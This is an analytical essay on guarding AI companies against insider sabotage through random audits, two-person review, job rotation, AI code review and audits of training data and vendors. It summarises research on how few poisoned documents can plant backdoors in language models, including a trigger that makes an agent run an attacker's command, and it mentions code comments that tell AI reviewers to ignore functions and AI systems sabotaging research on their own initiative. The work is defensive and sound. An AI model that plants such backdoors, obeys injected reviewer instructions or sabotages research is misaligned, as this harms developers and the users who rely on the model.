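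The threshold depends heavily on what else the agent could do for the service. If he is about to leave the company anyway, the service loses only the 10 it expects from being identified, and the threshold rises to 50%. If the service is also sure that nobody could trace him back to it, it has nothing to lose and no audit rate would deter it. A subtle flaw makes tracing less likely, because auditors who find it may not realise that an agent planted it. States may also care less about diplomatic consequences when they are close to war, which is when sabotaging a rival's models would be most valuable.

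Look-back audits should worry a state more than an individual with a grudge, because a backdoor is useful to a state only while it stays hidden, and it may need to stay hidden for years. Later discovery matters much less to a state that only wants to slow a rival down for six months.

### The executive

An executive might want a model that is secretly loyal to him, or one that passes a safety test before an important launch. He fears shareholders, courts and the press more than an internal audit team whose budget he controls, so a known audit rate for engineers does not directly deter him.

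Banerjee and Aarne think the temptation would be greatest during a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and give Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents for what powerful people do without accountability. The Volkswagen case also closely resembles a backdoor, because software in its diesel cars recognised the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution only then. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. Outside researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of moving cars. The equivalent for AI would be an auditor who answers to the board or a regulator and can test the model that the public uses.

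Most executives would still need help from engineers whose work is subject to audit, because few executives could write a convincing backdoor and slip it into a training run themselves. An engineer who expects to take the blame has a reason to refuse or to keep a copy of the instructions. This protection can fail when a whole team comes to treat cheating as part of the job, as when Volkswagen's engineers built software to cheat on emissions tests.

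### The recorder in the conference room

A criminal case at OpenAI gives some idea of what a physical inspection can find, though it concerns alleged spying on conversations rather than tampering with a model. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on about 30 September 2026 staff found a recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days.

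The OpenAI conference room where a listening device was found had no camera at the time. According to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras elsewhere had recorded an engineer near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. The complaint also says that he left a bag elsewhere in the building containing his wallet, his identification and another recorder. OpenAI dismissed him, and he was arrested on 9 October. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

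Prosecutors charged the former OpenAI engineer with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). On 24 November a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The defence says prosecutors have conceded that they found no new evidence for their theories about stolen trade secrets and work for a foreign state. In reply, prosecutors objected to the suggestion that their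 investigation was over (凤凰网, *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审*, 2026).

Whoever planted the recorder, anyone who looked behind the television could see that it didn't belong there, so such an inspection probably has a detection rate close to 100%. A flaw planted in training code is harder to find because it sits among thousands of legitimate lines and nothing marks it as out of place. Similarly, an inspector in an AI company's computer rooms can spot an unknown device far more easily than an altered setting.

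The chance of finding a physical device is limited by how often rooms are searched. If a room has a one in 30 chance of a random search each day, a device left there for two days has a 7% chance of being found, and one left for a week has a 21% chance. The news reports of the complaint do not say whether OpenAI's staff found the recorder through a routine search or by luck, so its quick discovery does not show how well such searches usually work.

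Auditors may learn more from how OpenAI handled the discovery than from the discovery itself. The device didn't reveal who had planted it. Staff watched the room without announcing what they had found, and obtained footage that prosecutors now rely on. Code auditors who find a suspicious change could similarly keep it out of the real training run without announcing it, then watch who comes back to it. Confronting the engineer at once would give him a chance to call it a bug.

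### Are the most dangerous insiders the least deterrable?

One objection to random audits is that they work best on the insiders who pose the least danger. Audits may deter a resentful junior engineer with a career to protect, but they may not deter a trained spy, a committed ideologue or a chief executive, who are the most able or most willing to carry out lasting sabotage.

Audits could deter most would-be saboteurs and still prevent little of the damage. For example, eight resentful employees might each do 1 unit of damage, and one state agent might do 50. If audits deter six of the employees but not the agent, total damage falls from 58 to 52, or by about 10%.

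Audits can also hinder people they do not deter. Without audits, the agent could make a crude change in an afternoon. To get past a suspicious reviewer, he needs a flaw that looks like an honest mistake and a plausible reason for having written it. He may need weeks to study the code, and he may have to replace one large change with several small ones, each of which could be selected for audit. If these obstacles make the attack fail or persuade his handlers to drop it in one case out of four, expected damage falls by another 12.5 units, twice the reduction from deterring six resentful employees.

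The attacker may also need accomplices, such as a reviewer who will approve the change or someone with access to the audit records. Anyone he approaches might report him. If each person has a 20% chance of doing so, an attacker who needs one accomplice avoids being reported 80% of the time, and one who needs three avoids it 51% of the time. These odds assume that he knows little about who would report him. An intelligence service would choose people carefully, and Bunn and Sagan's examples show that insiders at heavily guarded sites do find partners.

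The strength of this reply depends on how scarce skill and time are, and AI is making both less scarce. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said that OpenAI kept most of its code in one huge repository open to anyone with code access. The repository's complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. An insider with a capable coding agent might no longer need a year on the team, or a friend who knows the data pipeline, to find a good place to insert a flaw.

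However, using the company's own AI tools leaves a record. The complaint in the recorder case cites questions about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars that the accused engineer allegedly typed into an internal tool. If an insider asks a company agent which parts of the training code get the least review, his question goes into a log that auditors can read. A careful insider would use an outside model, but he would first have to get the code out of the company.

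## Two-person rules and audits of the reviewers

An insider who has found a good place for a flaw usually still needs somebody to approve the change. A two-person rule formally requires at least two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action. Unlike a random auditor, the second person is supposed to look at every change before it takes effect.

### From missile silos to banks

The best-known version of the rule comes from nuclear weapons. In the launch centres for American Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule also covers maintenance. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who knows nothing about warheads cannot be the second person.

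Banks split the combination of a vault between two employees and have one clerk enter a large payment and another approve it. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after it let the trader Nick Leeson run both the trading desk in Singapore and the office that checked its trades. But a second signature doesn't always help. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them almost $900 million. The three people who had to approve the payment all did, because they misunderstood the same software settings.

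### The National Security Agency after 2013

As a system administrator, Edward Snowden had access to far more than his job required him to see. In June 2013 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators had that level of access in parts of its networks. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most of them were contractors. According to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*, Alexander was considering requiring two people "with comparable levels of authority and experience" to be present whenever anyone opened highly sensitive data.

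The NSA soon adopted a two-person rule for its system administrators. Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, quotes a report that administrators could now move key information only with another administrator present, and that two people had to enter the server rooms together. Alexander warned that it would take time to change some 15,000 sites. According to The Daily Dot, the US military had already adopted a two-person rule after Bradley (now Chelsea) Manning's leaks, but two conspirators can defeat such a rule.

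Three years later the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined seven of the 40 security measures the NSA had drawn up after the leaks. The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of the 40. The inspectors visited four sites and found that the agency had only partly implemented two-person access to its data centres. At three of the sites, server racks and other sensitive equipment were unlocked, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys.

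An unlocked rack matters because two people who enter a room together may not watch each other the whole time. The NSA had also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access, which it tracked in a manually kept spreadsheet. It made some of them reapply, and the number then rose steadily. Heavy redactions, which FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) mentions, hide many of the details, and the four sites were not a random sample. Even so, the inspectors found that the agency had reported some measures as complete when it had only partly carried them out. An AI company that relies on a two-person rule should audit that rule too.

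### What security standards ask of AI companies

In software, the second person is usually a code reviewer. An engineer submits a change, and the system blocks it from the shared code until a colleague approves it. A company can control privileged access the same way. An administrator who wants to copy a model's weights asks for temporary permission, and somebody else decides whether to grant it.

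RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five security levels for AI companies. Starting at the third level, at least two people must approve updates to sensitive code, and engineers must have no way to bypass this, such as a command that forces a change through. The third level also requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new full copy of the weights. The fourth level adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles access to the weights can take effect. The delay is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. At the fifth level, nobody may interact with the system alone.

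RAND designed these levels to prevent theft, and notes that the integrity of the system is "not the focus" of its work. Its definition of sensitive code covers anything that can access the weights or affects security. That would probably include the code that updates a model during training, but might not include a data filter or the rules for scoring a model's answers, either of which a saboteur could use to plant a backdoor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the know-how behind the models, and also focuses on secrecy.

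Other proposals do cover tampering. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for companies that want to reach the highest security level, lists poisoned inputs among the threats. It calls for two people to authorise critical operations on the most capable models and suggests enforcing this with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. But it lets each company decide which actions need two people, so a change to the training data might still need only one. Banerjee and Aarne are more specific and want several people to authorise changes to datasets, updates to data filters and the release of a new model.

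### How approval fails

A reviewer who approves a change without reading it may save half an hour, and doing so rarely causes visible harm because nearly every change is innocent. Reviewers can therefore easily get into the habit of approving changes unread.

Reviewers may also defer to senior colleagues. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board studied 37 major airline accidents in which the crew had played a part. In 31 of them, somebody in the cockpit had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake, and the captain was usually the one flying. The study covered only accidents, so it can't show how often a first officer speaks up and prevents one. Still, a first officer's own life is at stake, while a junior engineer asked to approve his manager's change has much less reason to argue. Alexander's condition that the two people have comparable authority addresses this problem,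 but it is hard to meet when the head of the team wrote the change.

Collusion defeats the two-person rule, and a saboteur may not need a willing accomplice if one of the reviewers is a friend who trusts him and approves whatever he sends. If he can choose among 20 reviewers, he will choose that friend. Assigning the reviewer at random reduces his chance of getting the friend to 5%, provided that he can't withdraw the change and try again.

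Emergency exceptions give an insider another way round the two-person rule. When a training run fails at night and every hour of delay is expensive, most companies will want one engineer to be able to fix it alone. An insider could wait for such a failure or cause one. The US government's standard security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, advise organisations to consider the risks of a two-person rule when public safety depends on an immediate response. Public safety rarely depends on restarting a stalled training run immediately. A company that does allow exceptions can audit all of them the next day, which would be a modest amount of work if 30 of its 1,000 monthly changes were emergency fixes.

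Reviewers can miss sabotage when a change is too hard for them to understand or when they never see the part that matters. An attacker spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, then hid a backdoor in what looked like test files. The code that activated it was in the release package but not in the public repository. In March 2024 an engineer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. A careful reviewer of the repository could easily have missed it, but anyone who compared the repository with the package would have had a chance of catching it.

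### How many flaws reviewers find

Experiments on code review mostly use the kinds of flaw developers introduce by accident, which should be easier to find than something a skilled insider has hidden. In a 2021 study by Braz and colleagues, 146 developers reviewed a code change that failed to check user input, a common and well-known security flaw. The researchers told those who missed it that there was a flaw and let them look again. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) never did. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), the study provided some of the first evidence of how well developers detect security flaws in a practical review task.

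*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested what would help reviewers find security flaws. The researchers gave 150 people a code change with two planted flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience, and about two-thirds reviewed code every day. One group received no special instructions, and a second was asked to look for security problems. Two more groups were asked to do the same with a security checklist, which for one of them was tailored to the flaws in the change.

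Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a flaw. The checklists, even the tailored one, did not significantly improve on this. If "eight times" refers to probability, at most one in eight reviewers can have found a flaw without the instruction. If it refers to odds, as such results often do, it could mean a rise from 20% to 67%. Either way, ordinary review missed many flaws that the same kind of developer could have found.

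In a 2013 study, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate.

An instruction to look for security problems may also lose its effect once people hear it every day and find nothing. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, modelled on searching luggage, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Sabotage is presumably much rarer than that, so a reviewer who does well in an experiment may do considerably worse at work.

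### Does a second check make the first one worse?

In 2004 Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Each guard may relax because he expects the others to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Each new guard is also another potential insider threat.

An accident three years later fits the first part of his argument. In August 2007 a ground crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several groups should have checked the missiles, but nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. The crew member who was supposed to inspect all 12 missiles checked only the ones under one wing, which had dummy warheads.

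One reply is that a second reviewer still helps unless both reviewers become much less careful. Suppose a lone reviewer finds 40% of bad changes. Two who each work as hard as he does, and whose misses are independent, would find 64%. If each slackened and found only 20%, together they would find 36%, which is less than the lone reviewer finds. But two are better than one as long as each finds more than about 23%. Sagan's point about extra insiders is also weaker for code review, since someone can be allowed to approve a colleague's changes without being allowed to make unchecked changes of his own.

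Evidence from hospitals gives more support to Sagan. In a 2021 study, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses in an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses of medicine. The hospital required a second nurse to check most of these doses. In more than nine out of ten of those cases, the first nurse had told the second what to expect, and only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. The required checks did not significantly reduce errors. Code reviewers are also told what to expect when they read the author's explanation of a change before the change itself. A company could ask them to write down what the code does before they read the explanation.

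### Combining review with random audits

A later random audit gives the company another chance to find what a reviewer missed. If r is the share of bad changes that reviewers stop, and auditors examine a share a of the approved changes with a detection rate of d, the company finds

r + (1 − r)ad

of all bad changes. With r at 40%, a at 20% and d at 50%, the audit adds 60% × 20% × 50%, or 6 percentage points, for a total of 46%.

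Auditing a fifth of all changes can deter sabotage more than review does, even though review stops far more bad changes. A reviewer who spots a planted flaw will usually assume that it is a bug and ask the author to fix it, and the author loses nothing. If reviewers become suspicious of one in ten of the planted flaws they find, review catches only 4% of saboteurs. If auditors recognise sabotage whenever they find it, the audit catches another 6%.

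An insider who loses nothing when a reviewer rejects his change can also try again. If each attempt has a 60% chance of approval, he has a 94% chance of getting at least one of three approved. The company should therefore record rejected changes and audit people more often if they keep submitting serious flaws, although most of them will just be careless or working on difficult code.

The 46% figure also depends on auditors being as likely to find flaws that reviewers missed as any other flaws. Suppose instead that half of all planted flaws are plain and half are subtle. Reviewers find 80% of the plain ones, auditors find all of the plain ones, and neither group finds any subtle ones. Their separate detection rates are still 40% and 50%, but reviewers leave few plain flaws for the auditors to find, so the audit adds only 2 points and the total is 42%. If the auditors used different methods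 that found every subtle flaw and no plain ones, the total would be 50%.

### Auditing the approver

Audits can also improve the review itself. If an audit examines how a change was approved, the reviewer has a reason to read carefully. Increasing r from 40% to 50% would raise the total from 46% to 55%. To get the same result from more audits alone, the company would have to audit half of all approved changes.

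An auditor can pick a recent approval and ask the reviewer, without warning, to explain what the change does and what he checked. This works even if the change is innocent, as nearly all will be. The company can also slip harmless test flaws into the changes that reviewers receive and remove them before the code runs. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Test flaws let the company measure r, and they also make flaws less rare, which should help with the problem Wolfe and colleagues found.

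The penalty for missing a test flaw also has to be large enough to make careful reading worthwhile. Suppose that a careful reading takes 30 minutes, that one change in 50 contains a test flaw, and that a careful reader finds half of them. A reviewer who skips the reading raises his chance of failing a test by one percentage point. If he cares only about his own time, he will skip it unless failing a test seems to him at least as bad as 50 hours of work. An automatic email would not be enough to deter him, but losing the right to approve sensitive changes might be. But if the company punishes every missed flaw, reviewers will refuse difficult changes or object to everything, so it makes more sense to act on repeated failures.

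### Mandatory leave and job rotation

Some frauds need constant attention to stay hidden. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader in New York, hid losses of $1.1 billion from his employer, Daiwa Bank, for about 11 years until he confessed in 1995. The following year, the US Federal Reserve advised banks to make staff in sensitive positions take at least two consecutive weeks away each year while somebody else did their daily work. A trader who has to forge a new record every few days can't easily do so while on leave. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had reportedly taken only four days off in the previous year.

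At an AI company, leave would help against tampering that somebody has to keep up, such as interfering with jobs by hand. If a team's training jobs normally fail three times a week at random, the chance of no failures during a particular colleague's two-week absence is about 0.25%. The pattern is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because if 40 people take leave at different times, there is about a 9% chance that at least one innocent person's absence coincides with two weeks without failures. It would still justify checking the colleague's machines and login records. Leave does nothing against a backdoor already in the training data, because nobody has to maintain it.

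Rotation is more useful against hidden changes because a new engineer has to understand the code he takes over. He may ask about a filter's exception for one website that everyone else has stopped noticing. Rotation also separates pairs of people who have learned to approve each other's work, which is why the US government's controls recommend rotating approval duties.

Rotating reviewers also lets more people learn how the whole system works. But for data filters, Banerjee and Aarne recommend separate teams for different stages so that no insider understands the complete pipeline. A company could rotate reviewers within each stage, which would break up some partnerships without showing anyone all the defences.

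### When AI agents write and review the changes

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025, according to Banerjee and Aarne. This strains the two-person rule because human reviewers have not become faster. A reviewer who spends five hours a week on ten changes has 30 minutes for each, but only six minutes if agents raise the number to 50.

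AI agents also make it less clear who the two people are. If an engineer tells an agent to write a change and then approves it himself, the record may show an author and a reviewer, but only one person was involved. The company has to treat whoever gave the instructions as the author and require approval from somebody else.

AI reviewers could take on much of the reading. They can go through every line without getting bored, and the author's seniority need not affect their judgement. But if an AI also wrote the code, a reviewer based on the same model may miss the same flaws, and any backdoor in that model would be present in both. An insider with access to the reviewer's model can also test his flaw on it in private until it passes. Thiergart and colleagues warn of inputs designed to compromise AI code review, such as a code comment containing an instruction to ignore the next function.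 Using a different company's model for review would reduce some of these risks, but it might mean sending sensitive code outside the company.

Few outsiders know how well this works in practice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to report how much model-written code enters production without human review, what share of known bad behaviour their AI monitors flag, and how often the monitors raise false alarms. The false alarm rate matters more as the number of changes grows. If an AI reviewer wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 changes a month, people have to look into 100 false alarms, and they may start dismissing alarms without reading them.

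An audit deters only people with something to lose. An AI agent has no career or savings, so the threat has to fall on the people who instruct it and approve its work. An engineer who plants a flaw can now claim that the model made a mistake. To test that claim, auditors need a record of the engineer's instructions, the agent's output and any edits the engineer made afterwards, kept where the engineer can't alter it. If the agent added the flaw without being asked, the auditors should investigate the model, since Delaney and colleagues, among others, also worry about AI systems that sabotage research on their own initiative.

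Holding one engineer responsible for every flaw in thousands of changes that he had no time to read would be unfair. It also would not deter sabotage, because honest engineers would face nearly the same risk of punishment as a saboteur. A company can instead hold people responsible for what they control. The author answers for his instructions and edits, and the approver answers for doing the checks that the company requires. For a short list of changes, such as those to data filters, scoring code and the mix of training data, two people should read the code themselves, even if many AI agents have already read it.

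Thiergart and colleagues similarly would allow only tested and signed code to run where it has direct access to the most capable models' weights. AI agents could run experiments elsewhere, in confined environments, using code that humans have not fully reviewed. This makes it harder for a bad change to reach the weights directly, but researchers use the results of such experiments to decide how to train the next model. An insider who falsified a comparison between two datasets could persuade honest colleagues to choose the poisoned one, and both people who approved the change would have read it carefully and believed it was right.

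## Auditing training data and data vendors

Two people who approve a dataset can't read all of it. An auditor can read a random sample, but the chance of it containing a poisoned item depends on how many the saboteur had to plant. Researchers' estimates of that number are surprisingly small for some backdoors.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to teach each model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

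Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length, but 250 were enough, or 0.00016% of its training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. This matters for data vendors because many of them sell fine-tuning data.

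However, teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and of little use to most attackers. The experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive full post-training. In a smaller test with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Even the 13-billion-parameter model was far smaller than a frontier model.

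A more useful backdoor seems to take many more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text, or roughly 500,000 documents, then post-trained the models on clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts containing one kind of trigger, and on about 10% of those containing another kind.

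With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts worked. Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each of these smaller amounts, and in one comparison 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500, so the exact figures mean little. They also did not look for the smallest number of documents that would work reliably.

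It is unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. In the agent experiment, poisoning success rose steadily with model size. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, taught models to prefer one of two rival companies and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The two teams planted different behaviours in fairly small models, so neither result reliably predicts how easy frontier models are to poison.

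Planting a backdoor through fine-tuning can take far fewer than 250 poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. It found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, and that the backdoor began to work at 15 or fewer. An auditor therefore can't count on there being hundreds of poisoned examples to find in a vendor's data.

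### The chance that a sample contains poison

Suppose that a dataset contains k poisoned items and an auditor reads a randomly chosen fraction f of it. Each poisoned item stays out of the sample with probability 1 − f, so all k of them stay out with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

With 250 poisoned items, a 1% sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one, and a 0.1% sample has a 22% chance.

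| Poisoned items in the dataset | 0.1% sample | 1% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5% | 14% | 79% |
| 250 | 22% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 2,500 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Random audits are much more likely to come across poisoned data than a flaw hidden in code. If auditors examine 1% of code changes, an insider who hides a flaw in one change has a 1% chance of having that change examined. If an insider needs to plant 250 poisoned items in the training data, the auditor only has to come across one of them.

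The auditor also has to recognise a poisoned item when he reads it. If he recognises only one in ten, reading 1% of the data is no better than reading 0.1% and recognising every poisoned item, and the 92% chance of detection falls to 22%. That is barely enough to deter the insider in the earlier examples who would lose four times what he hoped to gain.

Even 22% may be too high because, as with repeated audits of the same code, an auditor who misses one item will probably miss others like it. If he has only a one-in-ten chance of being able to recognise this kind of poison, his chance of finding it in a 1% sample is a tenth of 92%, or about 9%.

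Resemblance among the 250 items can also help the auditor. A 1% sample has a 71% chance of containing at least two of them, and an auditor who would dismiss one odd answer may become suspicious when he sees the same oddity twice. One person reading the whole sample is more likely to notice the repetition than ten people reading a tenth each.

Some poisoned data looks innocent even on close inspection. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that an AI judge could not reliably filter out even when told exactly how the attack worked. Reading a larger sample does not help against such data. But the poisoned examples must make up a large share of the dataset. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A contractor who writes a small part of a large dataset would probably struggle to use this attack, but a vendor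 that supplies most of the dataset would not.

### Vendor batches and web data

A vendor might deliver a batch of 20,000 items. One person can read a 1% sample, or 200 items, in about two working days at five minutes each. A corpus of web text for pre-training might contain ten billion documents, so a 1% sample would be 100 million. At a minute per document, one person would need more than 800 years of full-time work to read them, so only software can read a sample that large.

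Reading a small sample of the web corpus would be almost useless against a backdoor, because the chance of finding a poisoned document depends on the fraction of the corpus that the auditor reads. An auditor who read 200 of the ten billion documents would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of drawing any of 250 poisoned ones.

Small random samples work better against a saboteur who wants to make the whole model worse than against one who wants to plant a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how a model's predictions of ordinary text get worse as the poisoned share of its training data grows. They used larger shares than backdoor researchers do because they were studying overall damage. If a saboteur had to poison 1% of the documents, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document,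 however large the corpus.

Auditors could sample the decisions that engineers make about web data. Suppose engineers make 200 decisions a month to add a source, loosen a filter or change the mix, and auditors examine 20 of them at random. An insider who adds a poisoned website has a 10% chance of being audited, but if that decision is selected, the auditor can concentrate on the site. If 250 of its 10,000 documents are poisoned, an auditor who reads 200 at random has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. The auditor can also ask the engineer why the site belongs in the corpus.

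### What gets past a filter

Filters are programs that check every document and discard the ones that look bad. Banerjee and Aarne estimated how much poisoned data an attacker would need to get past a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, using a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). If 250 documents are still enough to create a backdoor, the attacker has to supply 250,000 so that 250 survive. Those documents would contain 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus. If the filter removed 99%, the attacker would need 29 million tokens.

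These figures assume documents of 1,150 tokens. The poisoned documents in the original experiment averaged 1,680, which would raise the 287 million to 420 million tokens, still a tiny share. More importantly, the figures assume that the filter misses one poisoned document in a thousand, regardless of who wrote it. An insider who can write documents that the filter always misses needs only the original 250.

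Outsiders have a lower chance of getting poisoned data into a training corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment aimed at a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a modern corpus, so getting 250 in would take about 190,000 attempts. Most attempts fail because the page has no comment section. Ordinary quality filters remove most of the rest, but they removed pages with poisoned comments about as often as pages with normal ones, so they seem to stop poison mainly by discarding so many pages overall.

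A filter also discards some clean data. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would delete ten million clean documents from a corpus of ten billion. Deleting them harms nobody's reputation, so a company can tolerate far more false alarms about web pages than about its own engineers. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that many filters that do well in small tests delete so much good data at full scale that the model gets worse.

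Vendor datasets are small enough to screen with slower, more careful software, but the results of such screening are not encouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones, about the size of a small vendor batch. The methods tested included an AI judge, and most of the filter settings found none of the poisoned examples. A random 1% sample would have had a 63% chance of containing at least one, though a human reader might not have recognised it either.

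Some filters do better on other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for captioned images, which weakened a range of attacks while keeping more clean data than some rival methods. False alarms on clean datasets and attackers who adapt to the filter remain problems.

An insider can also attack the filter, by replacing it with a worse version or sabotaging its development. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples that a working filter should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. Someone who knows which samples the company uses could weaken the filter against other kinds of poisoned data while making sure it still catches those samples, so a person outside the filter team should choose new samples at random for each test.

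### Records of where data came from

A provenance record shows where an item came from and what has happened to it since. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and time of collection for a web page, and the model that wrote the text for AI-written text, since a compromised model could pass its hidden behaviour on to a model trained on its output. For a contractor's item, the record should name the contractor and anyone who changed the item afterwards. Developers should also log every filter and edit they apply to the data.

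With such records, a company can check some things without sampling. It can compute a digital fingerprint of every document that leaves the filter and compare the list with the fingerprints of the documents that enter the training run. If an insider added 250 documents after filtering, their fingerprints would be missing from the filter's list. The comparison covers all the data, much as the Danish tax office compares every tax return with employers' figures, and it works even if the poisoned documents look harmless.

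Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation describes as a rough note, recommends tracking all training data in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also suggests extra caution about data that the developer generates midway through training, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model might be able to tailor poisoned data to it. The note recommends using such data only if the developer has tracked and vetted its origin.

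An item can be poisoned even when its record is perfect, because a contractor may submit a poisoned answer under her own name. But once an auditor has found one bad item, he can use the record to pull everything else its author wrote. Suppose 400 contractors each wrote 50 of the 20,000 items in a batch, and one of them poisoned 15 of hers. A 1% sample has a 14% chance of including at least one of the 15. If the auditor recognises it, he can read her other 49 items in a few hours and may find the rest.

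Old datasets are worth keeping for the same reason. An auditor who reads a new batch has to look for every kind of poison. If a model later starts recommending insecure code, the auditor knows what to look for in the old data, and Banerjee and Aarne consider this narrower search more manageable. Auditors can't do a look-back audit of data if the company has kept only the finished model.

### Ways to audit a vendor

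Factories have long used acceptance sampling, which engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed in the 1920s. The buyer inspects a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if it finds no more than an agreed number of defects. An AI developer might read 200 randomly chosen items from a vendor's batch of 20,000 and accept the batch if no more than six contain mistakes.

That rule is sensible for careless work, but it is dangerous when data may be poisoned, because one poisoned item in a sample of 200 suggests that there are about 100 in the batch. The auditor should therefore count ordinary mistakes towards the limit of six but investigate any item that looks deliberately poisoned. The developer should also draw its own sample after delivery, so that the vendor can't predict which items will be checked.

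The developer can keep a batch of data out of training until the audit is over. Data can usually wait a week, whereas a fix to a running job often can't. The audit can then prevent damage as well as identify who caused it.

Auditing a sample costs much less than buying the data, even when only an expert can judge it. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a batch of 20,000 items that took two hours each to write would cost $16 million. Having a second lawyer spend half an hour on each of 200 items from the batch would cost $40,000.

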